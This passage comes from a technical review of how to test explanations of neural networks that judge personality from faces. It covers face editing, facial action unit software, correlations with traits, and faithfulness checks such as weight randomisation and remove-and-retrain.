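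Using real images doesn't remove this last problem, because the 50 strongest images for a unit come from the top of its range and don't show how it responds to an average applicant. Ventura and colleagues could have shown this by adding images from the middle and bottom of each unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues add that others have manipulated explanations based on real images too.

### The case for keeping the pictures

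*Don't trust your eyes* ends by recommending feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) largely accepts the criticism, including evidence that people learn more from real example images. It attributes the problems to unrealistic pictures and to using them in isolation, and it defends visualisation as a complement to other methods. It argues that visualisation can counter confirmation bias, since a researcher who expects a smile detector may be surprised by the picture. It also argues that a picture may need to look unnatural to expose a false cue that the network has picked up.

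In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to make better pictures by adjusting each image until the activity in several layers had a similar distribution to that produced by real reference images, instead of maximising a unit's response. A standard residual network assigned 99.9 per cent of the finished pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent for MACO, an established method. A separate model recognised 66.6 per cent of them, close to its 69.1 per cent for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people also found the pictures easier to understand.

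This answers the complaint that visualisations are illegible, and probably some of the complaint about unnatural processing. But VITAL is designed to match the activity inside the network, so a high similarity there would partly reflect that design. It also needs reference images. For a trait score, these would naturally be frames of high scorers, and if those people are both smiling and brightly lit, the picture may show both, as the average face does. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to activity that they estimate is more relevant to the unit. How well that works depends on the relevance estimates, which come from a heat-map method.

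A visualisation is a good source of guesses. If a unit's picture looks like glasses, the next step is to add glasses to some faces and see whether the score changes.

### Changing one thing in a face

Editing can separate the two networks that the averages couldn't. Take a woman who isn't smiling, sits in dim light and gets 0.5 from both:

| Edit | Smile network | Light network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
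| Add a smile | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Add bright light | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Add both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the original clips, smiles and bright light always occurred together. The edit separates them, because the researcher chooses which faces smile and changes nothing else. Any change in the score must therefore come from the edit.

Psychologists have used this approach with human judges. Güçlütürk and colleagues report that Walker and Vetter changed the shape and colour of faces in real photographs. The shape changes explained 82 to 90 per cent of the variation in personality judgements, and the colour changes explained 73 to 84 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100, so they aren't shares of a single total. The results make it more plausible that brightness and colour influence first impressions, but they come from people, not a network.

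Modern edits mostly rely on a generator, a network that has learned to turn a list of numbers into a realistic face. Each list is a point in the generator's latent space, and nearby points give similar faces. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, used the generator StyleGAN2, which describes each face with 512 numbers. They collected more than a million ratings of 1,004 generated faces on 34 attributes, including trustworthy, outgoing and smart. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts the average rating *y* from the numbers *z*, and then moved faces along the fitted weights *w*:

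$$y = w_0 + w \cdot z, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z + \beta w$$

The model's predicted trustworthiness for the face rises when *β* is positive and falls when it is negative. For most attributes, the model accounted for 50 to almost 80 per cent of the variation in ratings of faces it hadn't been fitted to.

Peterson and colleagues then checked whether people agreed. In 20 preregistered experiments with about 1,000 participants, they showed 50 faces at three levels of one attribute. Ten experiments used generated faces, and ten used photographs of real people that the researchers had converted into points in the latent space. Ratings rose with the level of the edit in every experiment except the one in which real faces were edited to look more familiar.

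The same method would work for a personality network. A researcher would run the 1,004 faces through it, fit *w* to the network's scores instead of people's ratings, edit new faces and score them again. The last step is essential because the fitted direction only reflects correlations in the 1,004 faces. Scoring the edited faces tests whether the edits cause the network's scores to change.

### Finding an edit for one person

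An applicant might prefer a more personal explanation, such as a counterfactual, which is the smallest change that would have raised their own score. A program can find it by following the network's gradient through the generator, which keeps the result looking like a face. Adjusting the pixels directly often raises the score by adding noise that people can't see.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to networks that judge celebrity photographs as attractive, young or feminine. Across many faces, the edits added make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows, so the networks had learned to associate these, among other features, with the labels. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) edits faces along scores for first impressions, which makes the human raters' biases visible.

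Such a picture is much easier to understand than a red patch over the mouth. But its quality depends on the generator, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. Some photographs have no close match in the latent space, so the applicant would receive an explanation for a slightly different face.

### When the edit changes more than it should

Generators learn from photographs which features tend to go together. Peterson and colleagues found that making a face look smarter sometimes added glasses. Making it look more outgoing produced a bigger smile but could also make existing glasses rounder and more cartoonish. If a personality network gave the "smarter" face a higher score for conscientiousness, the cause could be the glasses, the expression or both.

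Correlated traits have the same problem. In the ratings, happy and outgoing correlated at 0.93, so an edit for one will usually change the other. Peterson and colleagues describe a way to hold one attribute *t* fixed while changing another, *s*, by subtracting the part of *s* that points in the direction of *t*:

$$s' = s - t\,\frac{s \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a latent space has only two dimensions, the "outgoing" direction *s* is (3, 1), and the "happy" direction *t* is (2, 0). The product *s* · *t* is 6 and the squared length of *t* is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 times (2, 0) from *s* and leaves (0, 1). Moving along (0, 1) doesn't change the predicted happiness. But only about a third of the original direction's length remains, so most of the change that made the face look outgoing also made it look happier.

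The correction holds exactly for the linear model's prediction, but people may still find the edited face happier. Features that nobody has rated, including identity, can change freely. If older faces look smarter to the raters, a "smarter" edit may age the person. A researcher can use a face-recognition network to check whether the edited picture still matches the original, though a match doesn't rule out smaller changes.

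Newer image editors take instructions in plain words, which makes unwanted changes harder to control. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three of these editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned skin tone, race or gender. Depending on the editor, 62 to 71 per cent of the results had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people and 44 per cent for White people.

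Those percentages come from two AI models that compared the pictures. Human raters saw less lightening in a sample of 500. On a scale where 3 means no change, their average scores for the editors were about 3.2, while the models' averages were between 3.5 and 3.6. The human ratings did confirm that the change differed between racial groups.

Lightening is a particular problem with a personality network because high scorers in the First Impressions dataset had brighter average faces, so the network may score brighter faces higher. An editor that adds a smile and slightly lightens the skin could therefore raise the score even if smiles have no effect on it. Seo and colleagues didn't test instructions to smile, but it isn't safe to assume that those edits change only the smile.

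### Checking the edits

One precaution is to restrict the edit and check the result. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of each of 48 photographs, changing only the apparent race and gender. They told the image editor to keep the clothes, pose, lighting, background and expression. The intended race and gender were both recognisable in 97.9 per cent of the pictures, and the researchers tested whether leftover flaws, such as slightly different expressions, could explain their results. Five models that accept images and text still responded differently to the versions. For example, when asked who earned more, they tended to choose the male version of the same photograph.

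*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) describes a check that doesn't depend on the editor changing only the intended feature. A generator produces a grid of faces in which, say, hair gets longer from left to right and skin gets darker from top to bottom. People then rate what they see in each face. If changing the hair length also makes a face look older, the analysis can use the ratings to account for it. However, this only works for features that the raters are asked about.

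Another option is to build the network under study into the generator's training. *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (2022) describes StylEx, which does this to learn controls specific to one classifier. These controls are more likely to cover the features the classifier uses, including ones a researcher wouldn't have thought to vary.

For a personality network, a careful experiment would first pass each face through the generator unedited, since the generator alone may smooth the skin and change the score. It would then add the smile and the brighter light separately and together, as in the table of the two networks, and repeat the comparison with a second editor. If the score rises with the smile at every level of brightness and with both editors, the smile is probably causing the increase.

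## What does a correlation with facial action units establish?

Editing one feature of a face takes a good image generator and a lot of checking, so many researchers use the simpler method of measuring muscle movements in existing videos and correlating them with personality scores. Action units (AUs) are convenient because they have names. "AU12 correlates 0.3 with extraversion" seems more informative to an applicant than a red patch over the mouth on a heat map.

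### Four claims about a smile

That sentence could mean several things, depending on where the extraversion scores came from:

| Claim | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Smiling people seem more extraverted | Correlates AU12 with observers' ratings |
| Smiling people describe themselves as more extraverted | Correlates AU12 with questionnaire scores |
| The network's activity goes along with smiling | Correlates AU12 with the network's scores, or with a unit inside it |
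| Smiling changes the network's score | Changes AU12 and nothing else, then runs the network again |

Only the last claim explains a score. The other three can all be true of a network that ignores smiles, and they don't even imply each other. Suppose AU12 correlates 0.3 with observers' ratings, and a network's predictions correlate 0.7 with the same ratings. It is tempting to conclude that AU12 must also correlate with the predictions, but the arithmetic only limits that correlation to a wide range:

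$$0.3 \times 0.7 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.3^2)(1-0.7^2)} = 0.21 \pm 0.68$$

The correlation between AU12 and the predictions could be as high as 0.89 or as low as −0.47. Values near either end would be surprising, but the only way to find the actual value is to measure it directly.

### How software measures muscle movements

In the Facial Action Coding System, a trained person goes through a video frame by frame and gives each AU an intensity from 0 (absent) to 5. This is very slow, so personality researchers often use software such as the free program OpenFace. According to Wu and colleagues, version 2.0 works roughly like this:

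1. A small neural network finds the face.
2. A second model locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
3. The program describes the skin texture by counting how many edges run in each direction in each small patch.
4. Older machine-learning models, called support vector machines, turn the texture and the landmark positions into 17 AU intensities and 18 yes-or-no answers.

Newer programs replace the hand-designed texture description with neural networks. LibreFace trains a large network and then trains a smaller, faster one to imitate it. OpenFace 3.0 uses one network for several tasks, but it estimates only whether an AU is present and no longer estimates its intensity.

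Wu and colleagues ran these programs and their own toolkit, OpenAHBU, on the same test data from six datasets. The table shows F1 scores for detecting whether an AU is present. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector. A detector that misses half the movements and is wrong half the times it reports one gets 0.5.

| Dataset | OpenFace 2.0 | LibreFace | OpenFace 3.0 | OpenAHBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D (emotional tasks in a laboratory) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
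| DISFA (people watching a video in a laboratory) | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| RAF-AU (photographs from the internet) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Aff-Wild2 (YouTube videos) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| CK+ (posed expressions) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| CASME II (people hiding their expressions) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Aff-Wild2 is the closest match to the First Impressions clips because both come from YouTube. OpenFace 2.0's F1 on Aff-Wild2 is less than half its F1 on BP4D. Some of that gap may not reflect worse detection, since F1 also depends on how common each AU is and the Aff-Wild2 labels are partly automatic. OpenAHBU had an advantage because its training data came from all six datasets.

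Action unit intensities are harder to check because only BP4D and DISFA have suitable labels, and together they contain 68 people, all filmed in laboratories. OpenFace 2.0 reached an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of 0.69 on BP4D and 0.67 on DISFA. LibreFace 2.0 reached 0.54 on BP4D and 0.89 on DISFA. Its developers trained it on data from both datasets, so some of the test participants may also have appeared in its training data.

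The errors also differ widely between AUs. OpenAHBU's best intensity model had an agreement of 0.96 for parted lips (AU25) and 0.85 for raised lip corners (AU12), but only 0.52 for lowered lip corners (AU15), 0.48 for dimpling (AU14) and 0.33 for stretched lips (AU20). For tightened lips (AU23), which have no intensity labels, the best presence detector had an F1 of 0.38. Part of the problem is that some movements are rare. In the presence data, AU25 occurs about 220 times as often as wrinkled nose (AU9).

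None of these figures is broken down by head pose, demographic group, or whether the person is talking. Speech is a concern for personality research because the First Impressions clips show people talking. Talking parts the lips (AU25) and drops the jaw (AU26) whatever the speaker's expression. The DISFA participants were watching a video, so software that learned from their recordings was probably trained on much less talking.

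Random errors make correlations smaller. If the software's AU12 scores correlate 0.7 with the real movement, and the real movement correlates 0.3 with a trait, the researcher will find a correlation of about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Systematic errors are worse because they can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose the software scores the lines beside an older person's mouth as lowered lip corners. Its AU15 scores will then correlate with any trait that observers attribute more, or less, to older people, even if nobody in the videos lowered their lip corners.

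### Muscle movements and traits

Several studies support the claim about observers' ratings. Ventura and colleagues cite a study of video blogs by Biel, Teijeiro-Mosquera and Gatica-Perez, which found a significant correlation between vloggers' facial expressions and viewers' impressions of their personality. That study measured expressions of emotion, not individual AUs. Wu and colleagues describe two more studies. Kenny and colleagues had separate groups rate the behaviour and personality of people in 20-second videos, and those who smiled more seemed more extraverted and agreeable. Witkower and colleagues used software to measure AUs in photographs of posed smiles, and found that higher AU12 and AU14 were associated with higher perceived conscientiousness.

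The last result depends partly on AU14, which even OpenAHBU measures poorly. Kenny and colleagues avoided the problem by having people judge the smiling, which is slower but doesn't rely on software.

Studies of self-reported traits are easy to confuse with these because the methods look the same. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion*, summarise three studies of facial movement and personality:

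- **Cai and Liu** tracked 70 points on the face in ordinary videos and predicted Big Five scores from their movements. The predictions correlated moderately with questionnaire scores, so these were self-reported traits. The 70 points aren't AUs, and the result concerns all of them together.
- **Gavrilescu and Vizireanu** used AU intensities from every frame to predict sixteen personality factors, which come from a self-report questionnaire. Accuracy was above 80 per cent on several traits.
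- **Raj and Mandal** ran OpenFace 2.0 on conversations between two people and found at least seven AUs with significant links to the Big Five.

An accuracy of 80 per cent means little unless we know how the participants were distributed across a trait's categories. If four fifths of them fall into one category, a program that always predicts that category is right 80 per cent of the time.

Raj and Mandal tested 17 AUs against five traits, which makes 85 correlations. About four of these would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance, typically involving three or four different AUs. They found links for seven AUs, which is more than that, but not by enough to ignore whether they corrected for the number of tests. Zhang and colleagues also don't mention whether participants rated themselves or were rated by others, so it isn't clear which of the first two claims the links support.

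A network trained on First Impressions has learned only from strangers' judgements, so even a perfect correlation with self-reports wouldn't explain how it arrived at a score. Such a correlation would be relevant to whether the score is true.

### Predicting ratings from 17 muscle movements

Ventura and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict the First Impressions labels for apparent personality from 17 OpenFace AU intensities alone. Its accuracy was about 0.886. They call this a fair result and take it as a sign that AUs influence trait judgements.

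They don't compare this accuracy of 0.886 with that of a constant guess, which was 0.881 on the official test set, according to Escalante and colleagues. The average error was therefore 0.114 instead of 0.119, or about 4 per cent lower than with a constant guess. The network that Ventura and colleagues trained on cropped faces had an error about 26 per cent lower than a constant guess.

A 4 per cent reduction in error still implies a modest correlation. If the labels and errors follow bell curves, the typical error shrinks in proportion to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between predictions and labels, so a 4 per cent reduction corresponds to an *r* of about 0.28 and a 26 per cent reduction to about 0.67. The AUs therefore probably contain some information about first impressions, but far less than the network extracted from the same faces. Measurement errors in OpenFace may account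 for part of the difference. A linear model also can't represent combinations, such as a smile that counts only if the cheeks rise with it.

This experiment did not use the network. The linear model predicts the crowd's ratings from AUs, which is evidence for the first claim in the table. To study the network, one would fit the same model to the network's *scores* and report how much of their variation the 17 AUs explain, though this would still be only a correlation.

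Wu and colleagues added AU estimates to networks that already predict apparent personality from video. The concordance correlation of their best network stayed at 0.728 when they added AU intensities and fell to 0.727 when they added yes-or-no detections. A weaker network improved from 0.718 to 0.722 with either. They suggest that the best network had already captured most of the useful behaviour. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if AUs contained little useful information.

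### Adding muscle movements to interview transcripts

Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit from combining AUs with the words of a job interview. They used recordings of 644 people who each answered six questions on video without a live interviewer. Trained raters scored each person from 1 to 5 on four traits of HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five: honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Even though the raters were trained, their scores also reflect apparent traits.

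The system turns the muscle movements into words before it predicts anything:

1. OpenFace estimates 17 AU intensities for every frame.
2. A program finds moments when the picture changes most and keeps seven frames around each.
3. A search procedure chooses a subset of AUs for each trait.
4. GPT-4o, a language model, describes the movements in each group of frames in plain English and then merges the descriptions into one summary.
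5. A smaller language model reads the summary together with the transcript of the answer, and a final linear layer outputs the score.

The average video has about four such moments, so the summary covers only about 29 frames, roughly a second of video.

Zhang and colleagues then removed one component at a time. The table shows the mean squared error on the test set of 130, where lower is better.

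| Version | Honesty-humility | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and selected AUs | 0.156 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.108 | 0.140 |
| Transcript only | 0.166 | 0.161 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.157 |
| Transcript and all AUs | 0.164 | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.175 |
| Selected AUs only | 0.202 | 0.321 | 0.276 | 0.216 | 0.254 |

Removing the AU descriptions raised the average error by 12 per cent, while removing the transcript raised it by 81 per cent. The AUs helped most with conscientiousness, but the transcript alone did better for agreeableness. Using all 17 AUs was worse on average than using none, so the benefit depends on choosing the right ones.

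That makes the benefit look fragile, and so does another of their experiments, which varied the number of frames around each moment. With seven frames the average error was 0.140, but with nine it was 0.166, which is worse than ignoring the face. The error for conscientiousness rose from 0.108 to 0.220. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nine frames mix several facial events together. But two extra frames last less than a tenth of a second at ordinary frame rates, so it would be odd for facial behaviour to matter that much more with seven frames than with nine. Repeating each version with different random starting points would show how much of the difference is noise.

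The AUs predicted the raters' scores poorly without a language model. When Zhang and colleagues fed the selected intensities to a small recurrent network as plain numbers, its predictions correlated 0.22 with the scores for extraversion, 0.16 for conscientiousness, and slightly below zero for the other two traits. Only the correlation for extraversion was statistically significant.

Four AUs came up repeatedly in the selected subsets: raised cheeks (AU6), raised lip corners (AU12), stretched lips (AU20) and tightened lips (AU23). Zhang and colleagues interpret the first two as a genuine smile and the others as signs of attention, judgement or slight tension. The smile interpretation is believable, but AU20 and AU23 are among the movements that software measures worst. An interviewee's lips also stretch and tighten in ordinary speech, so the search may have picked up something about how people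 talk.

The descriptions can also contain movements that never happened. When GPT-4o received one frame instead of several, it often described changes over time, which a single frame can't show.

Removing the AUs and retraining shows that they contained useful information about the raters' scores, at least with these settings. It doesn't show how much the finished system relied on an applicant's face. To measure that, one could swap two applicants' AU summaries without retraining the system or changing their transcripts, and see how much its scores change.

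### Matching muscle movements to units in the network

Ventura and colleagues searched their face network for units that respond to particular AUs. For each AU, they took the 50 test frames with the highest intensity according to OpenFace. For each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, they took the 50 frames that activated it most. They then looked for the unit whose 50 frames overlapped most with the AU's 50.

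Two random lists of 50 from 2,000 frames share 50 × 50 / 2,000 = 1.25 frames on average. But the best of 512 random lists will do much better than that, usually sharing five or six. Ventura and colleagues allow for this in their formula for the probability of a best match of at least *k* frames:

$$p = 1-\left(1-\sum_{i=k}^{N}\frac{\binom{F-N}{N-i}\binom{N}{i}}{\binom{F}{N}}\right)^{U}$$

*F* is the number of frames (2,000), *N* is the length of each list and *U* is the number of units (512). The fraction is the chance that one random list shares exactly *i* frames with the AU's list, and the sum is the chance that it shares *k* or more. One minus the sum is the chance that it shares fewer than *k*, and raising this to the power of 512 gives the chance that all 512 units do. The chance of sharing ten or more frames is about 1 in 5.5 million for a single unit and about 1 in 11,000 for at least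 one of the 512.

| Best match | AUs | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | AU12 (lip corners up), AU15 (lip corners down) | 0.00009 |
| 9 of 50 | AU23 (lips tightened) | 0.001 |
| 7 of 50 | AU2, AU5, AU10, AU20, AU26 | 0.086 |
| 6 of 50 | AU1, AU4, AU6, AU9, AU14, AU17, AU25, AU45 | 0.44 |
| 5 of 50 | AU7 | 0.97 |

Three of the 17 AUs match a unit better than chance, and all three would survive a further correction for testing 17 AUs.

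However, the formula treats the frames as independent, and many of the test clips show the same speaker in the same video. If a unit responds to something about one woman's face, several of her clips will be on its list. If OpenFace also overestimates AU15 on her face, the same clips will be on the AU15 list. In an extreme case, the test set would consist of 1,000 pairs of near-identical frames, and both members of a pair would always make a list together. Each list would then hold 25 pairs, and a match of ten frames would be a match of five pairs. The average overlap would still be 1.25 frames, but *p* would rise from 0.00009 to about 0.12. The real test set is less repetitive than this, so the correct *p* lies between those two values.

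This problem may be visible in the results. By the formula, only one or two of the 17 AUs should have a best match of seven or more frames by chance, but eight do. Many units may really be loosely related to AUs, but repeated speakers would also raise the overlap for nearly every AU at once. Keeping only one clip per speaker would help to tell these explanations apart.

The test can also miss a real detector. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 frames show a smile, and one unit responds equally strongly to every smile and to nothing else. Its top 50 frames will be an arbitrary selection from those 500. The 50 strongest smiles also come from those 500, so the two lists will share about 50 × 50 / 500 = 5 frames. A perfect smile detector would therefore do no better on this test than the best of 512 random units. Correlating the AU's intensity with the unit's response over all the frames would easily identify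 the detector.

Unit 108 is the best match for AU12, but only ten of the 50 frames that activate it most are also among the strongest smiles. Ventura and colleagues don't report whether the unit affects any score. In the 2016 winner's design, only pooling and a rescaling step separate this layer from the final weights, so anyone with such a network could look up how much each unit counts towards each trait.

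### How a correlation can disappear

Correlating AUs with the network's scores directly would be more informative than matching lists, but lighting could still mislead the researcher. Suppose AU12 correlates 0.30 with predicted extraversion. People who smile a lot in their videos may also have better lighting, so AU12 correlates 0.6 with brightness, and brightness correlates 0.5 with the prediction. A partial correlation estimates what remains between AU12 (*a*) and the prediction (*p*) among people with the same lighting (*l*):

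$$r_{ap\cdot l} = \frac{r_{ap}-r_{al}\,r_{pl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{al}^2)(1-r_{pl}^2)}} = \frac{0.30-0.6\times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.36)(1-0.25)}} = 0$$

Among equally well-lit people, smiling does not help predict the score. We would expect the full correlation of 0.30 from a network that responds to brightness and ignores smiles.

In practice, the partial correlation rarely falls to zero, because researchers can't measure lighting perfectly. If their measure of brightness correlates only 0.8 with the actual brightness, the two correlations shrink to 0.48 and 0.40, and the partial correlation is 0.13 instead of zero. The researcher would then report a small effect of smiling that doesn't exist.

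A partial correlation of zero can be misleading too. A broad smile shows the teeth, which makes the face brighter. If the network detects smiles by the white patch between the lips, adjusting for the brightness of the face removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for. Researchers also can't adjust for every other way in which smiling people may differ, such as age, gender, make-up, camera quality and how close they sit to the lens.

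Comparing frames from the same clip avoids many of these problems with little extra work. Networks like the 2016 winner score each frame separately, so a researcher can check whether the score rises when someone starts to smile. The person's age, make-up, room and camera stay the same throughout. The head may still move and the lips may still form words, but if the correlation also holds within a clip, it is much harder to attribute to something other than the smile.

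### Showing that the network uses a movement

The most direct test is to edit a face so that one AU changes and everything else stays fixed. For AU12, a researcher could make a series of pictures in which the lip corners rise in steps from intensity 0 to 5. AU software can help check whether other movements changed too. Real smiles usually also raise the cheeks (AU6), so the researcher has to decide whether to test raised lip corners alone, which may look false, or a whole smile.

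Another approach is to leave the face alone and remove the information about the AU from inside the network. The network's last step multiplies a list of features *f* by the trait's weights *w*. A researcher can find the direction *u* in which the features change as AU12 gets stronger, and then set every face to the average *f̄* along that direction. If *u* has length 1, the total before the squashing function changes by

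$$\Delta = -\big((f-\bar f)\cdot u\big)\,(w\cdot u)$$

The first factor is how much this face's AU12 differs from the average, and the second is how much the trait's weights respond to AU12. If the second factor is zero, the score doesn't change, even if one can read the smile's strength perfectly from the features.

Suppose two networks compute the same two features, and the first feature measures only smiling. Each network predicts a trait by multiplying the features by its own weights and adding the results. One person has features (3, 1), and we remove the first feature by replacing its value with its average, 1. In a network with weights (0, 2), the prediction stays at 2. In a network with weights (0.5, 2), it falls from 3.5 to 2.5. AU12, the action unit for smiling, correlates equally well with the first feature in both networks, but only the second network uses that feature to predict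 the trait.

This method has the same weakness as the average faces. If smiling people in the training clips also had better lighting, the direction for AU12 will include some information about lighting, and removing the direction will remove that too. Finding the direction from frames with similar lighting helps, as does comparing the change in score with the change from removing random directions.

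### Training a network to explain itself with muscle movements

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, build this kind of test into training. Their network converts a face into a list of AU strengths between 0 and 1 and makes its prediction from that list alone. They also supply a graph of which AUs should cause which answer. During training, they repeatedly set one AU to zero. If the graph lists that AU as a cause, the prediction must move in the right direction by at least a minimum amount. If the graph doesn't list it, the network is penalised for any change in the prediction.

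They worked on pain and emotion, not personality. Pain is a convenient case because one common score is simply a sum of AU intensities:

$$\text{pain} = \text{AU4} + \max(\text{AU6},\text{AU7}) + \max(\text{AU9},\text{AU10}) + \text{AU43}$$

These are lowered brows, tightened eyes, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and closed eyes. Since the formula defines the score, we know exactly which AUs a network should use. Huynh and colleagues trained on 24 people with shoulder pain and tested on a 25th, repeating this for each person.

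| | Ordinary training | With the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the AUs used and the pain formula | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Irrelevant AUs leave the prediction unchanged | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Pain detection (AUC) | 0.83 | 0.79 |

AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random frame with pain above a random frame without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary network detected pain slightly better, though it hardly relied on the AUs that define the pain score. Similarly, a personality network's predictions could closely match the ratings of observers who respond to smiles, even if the network uses something other than smiles.

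Huynh and colleagues then trained networks to recognise emotions and gave one of them a scrambled graph. Its agreement with the scrambled graph was 0.71, compared with 0.44 for the real one, so the training makes a network follow whatever graph it is given. When the graph was learned from unreliable AU labels, only 24 per cent of the AUs that the network relied on were actually present in the face, compared with 59 per cent when the graph came from established descriptions of emotional expressions.

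They also attached a language model that puts the explanation into words. Without constraints on its output, the text was unreliable. When they set an AU to zero inside the network, the text stopped mentioning it in only 6 per cent of cases. This rose to 62 per cent after they made it much harder for the language model to name an AU that the network had classified as absent.

The same testing procedure would work for personality. One could build a trait network that first estimates AUs, set its AU12 estimate to zero, and check that both the extraversion score and the written explanation change. But this only changes a value inside the network, so the test can't show whether the network's "AU12" measures lip corners or partly measures lighting.

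Personality has no such known answer, because no formula defines conscientiousness as a sum of muscle movements. A developer would have to base the graph on studies like those of Witkower or Kenny and their colleagues, or make it up, and the network would follow it either way. As with any retraining, the explanations would apply only to the new network.

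## How can one test whether an explanation describes the network?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drives the network's output. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful heat map marks every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Nobody can check this by eye, because we don't already know which regions influence the output.

### Why a sensible-looking map is weak evidence

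People expect the eyes and mouth to matter, so a map that highlights them looks right even if it doesn't describe the network. A face detector not trained to predict personality would mark the same area, and so would an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an edge detector's output looks strikingly similar to the maps from several popular methods.

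Suppose a faithful method highlights the eyes and mouth in 90 per cent of cases, and a method that only traces edges does so in 85 per cent. If you initially thought a method was equally likely to be either kind, seeing such a map should raise your estimate of the probability that it is faithful from 50 per cent to 51.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that don't require knowing the right answer. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers:

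1. Draw the map for the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights of the layer nearest the output and draw the map again.
3. Work down through the layers until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first one.

One can test a map by replacing the network's learned weights with random values. A map that stays the same can't be describing anything the network learned. In an object-recognition network, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced practically the same map no matter how much of the network was random.

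Integrated gradients gave an intermediate result. This method averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird was still visible after the network's weights had been scrambled in several stages, but the plus and minus signs became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The outline came from the photograph and only the signs depended on the learned weights, so a personality map drawn without signs could leave out the only part that describes the network.

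Grad-CAM's pass was also not clear-cut, because on one measure of visual similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did.

The second test compares the properly trained network's maps with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. On pictures of handwritten digits, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, while guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

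The test with shuffled labels is harder to interpret for faces. A network that has to memorise a random extraversion score for each of 6,000 clips will probably do so by recognising people by their eyes and mouths. Even a perfectly faithful map could then look much the same with real and shuffled labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a related objection, that the result of weight randomisation depends on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and looked different for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised.

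Even a method that produced random noise would pass, because its map would change every time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls both tests necessary but not sufficient. It lists deconvolution and guided backpropagation as failing weight randomisation, which casts some doubt on the smile-shaped pictures that Grant and colleagues made with deconvolution. Their pictures of evidence for and against "happy" differed, so the last layer's weights had some effect, but nobody knows how much of the rest of the pictures would stay the same if the network's weights were scrambled.

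Researchers still routinely use weight randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares the maps before and after randomisation using two kinds of correlation, one of which gives higher similarity than the other. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes important shortcomings in the test and uses it as a complementary check. That seems about right, because passing the test is not enough to show that an explanation describes the network, though failing it is informative.

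### Deleting the marked pixels and retraining

If a map marks the pixels that matter, deleting them should hurt the network's predictions. But deletion also produces unnatural pictures, which can upset a network by themselves. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining, in a procedure they call remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

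1. Draw a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Test it on the altered test images. The further its accuracy falls, the better the map.

Deleting 90 per cent of the pixels at random cut the original object-recognition network's accuracy from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A network retrained on the damaged pictures reached 63.5 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects.

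Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than deleting pixels at random or using an edge detector. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of a picture did far better than either control.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is limited because the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps. If the procedure deletes every mouth, the retrained network may learn to detect smiles from the cheeks, so that accuracy hardly drops.

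Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps without using the network again. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a newer variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases.

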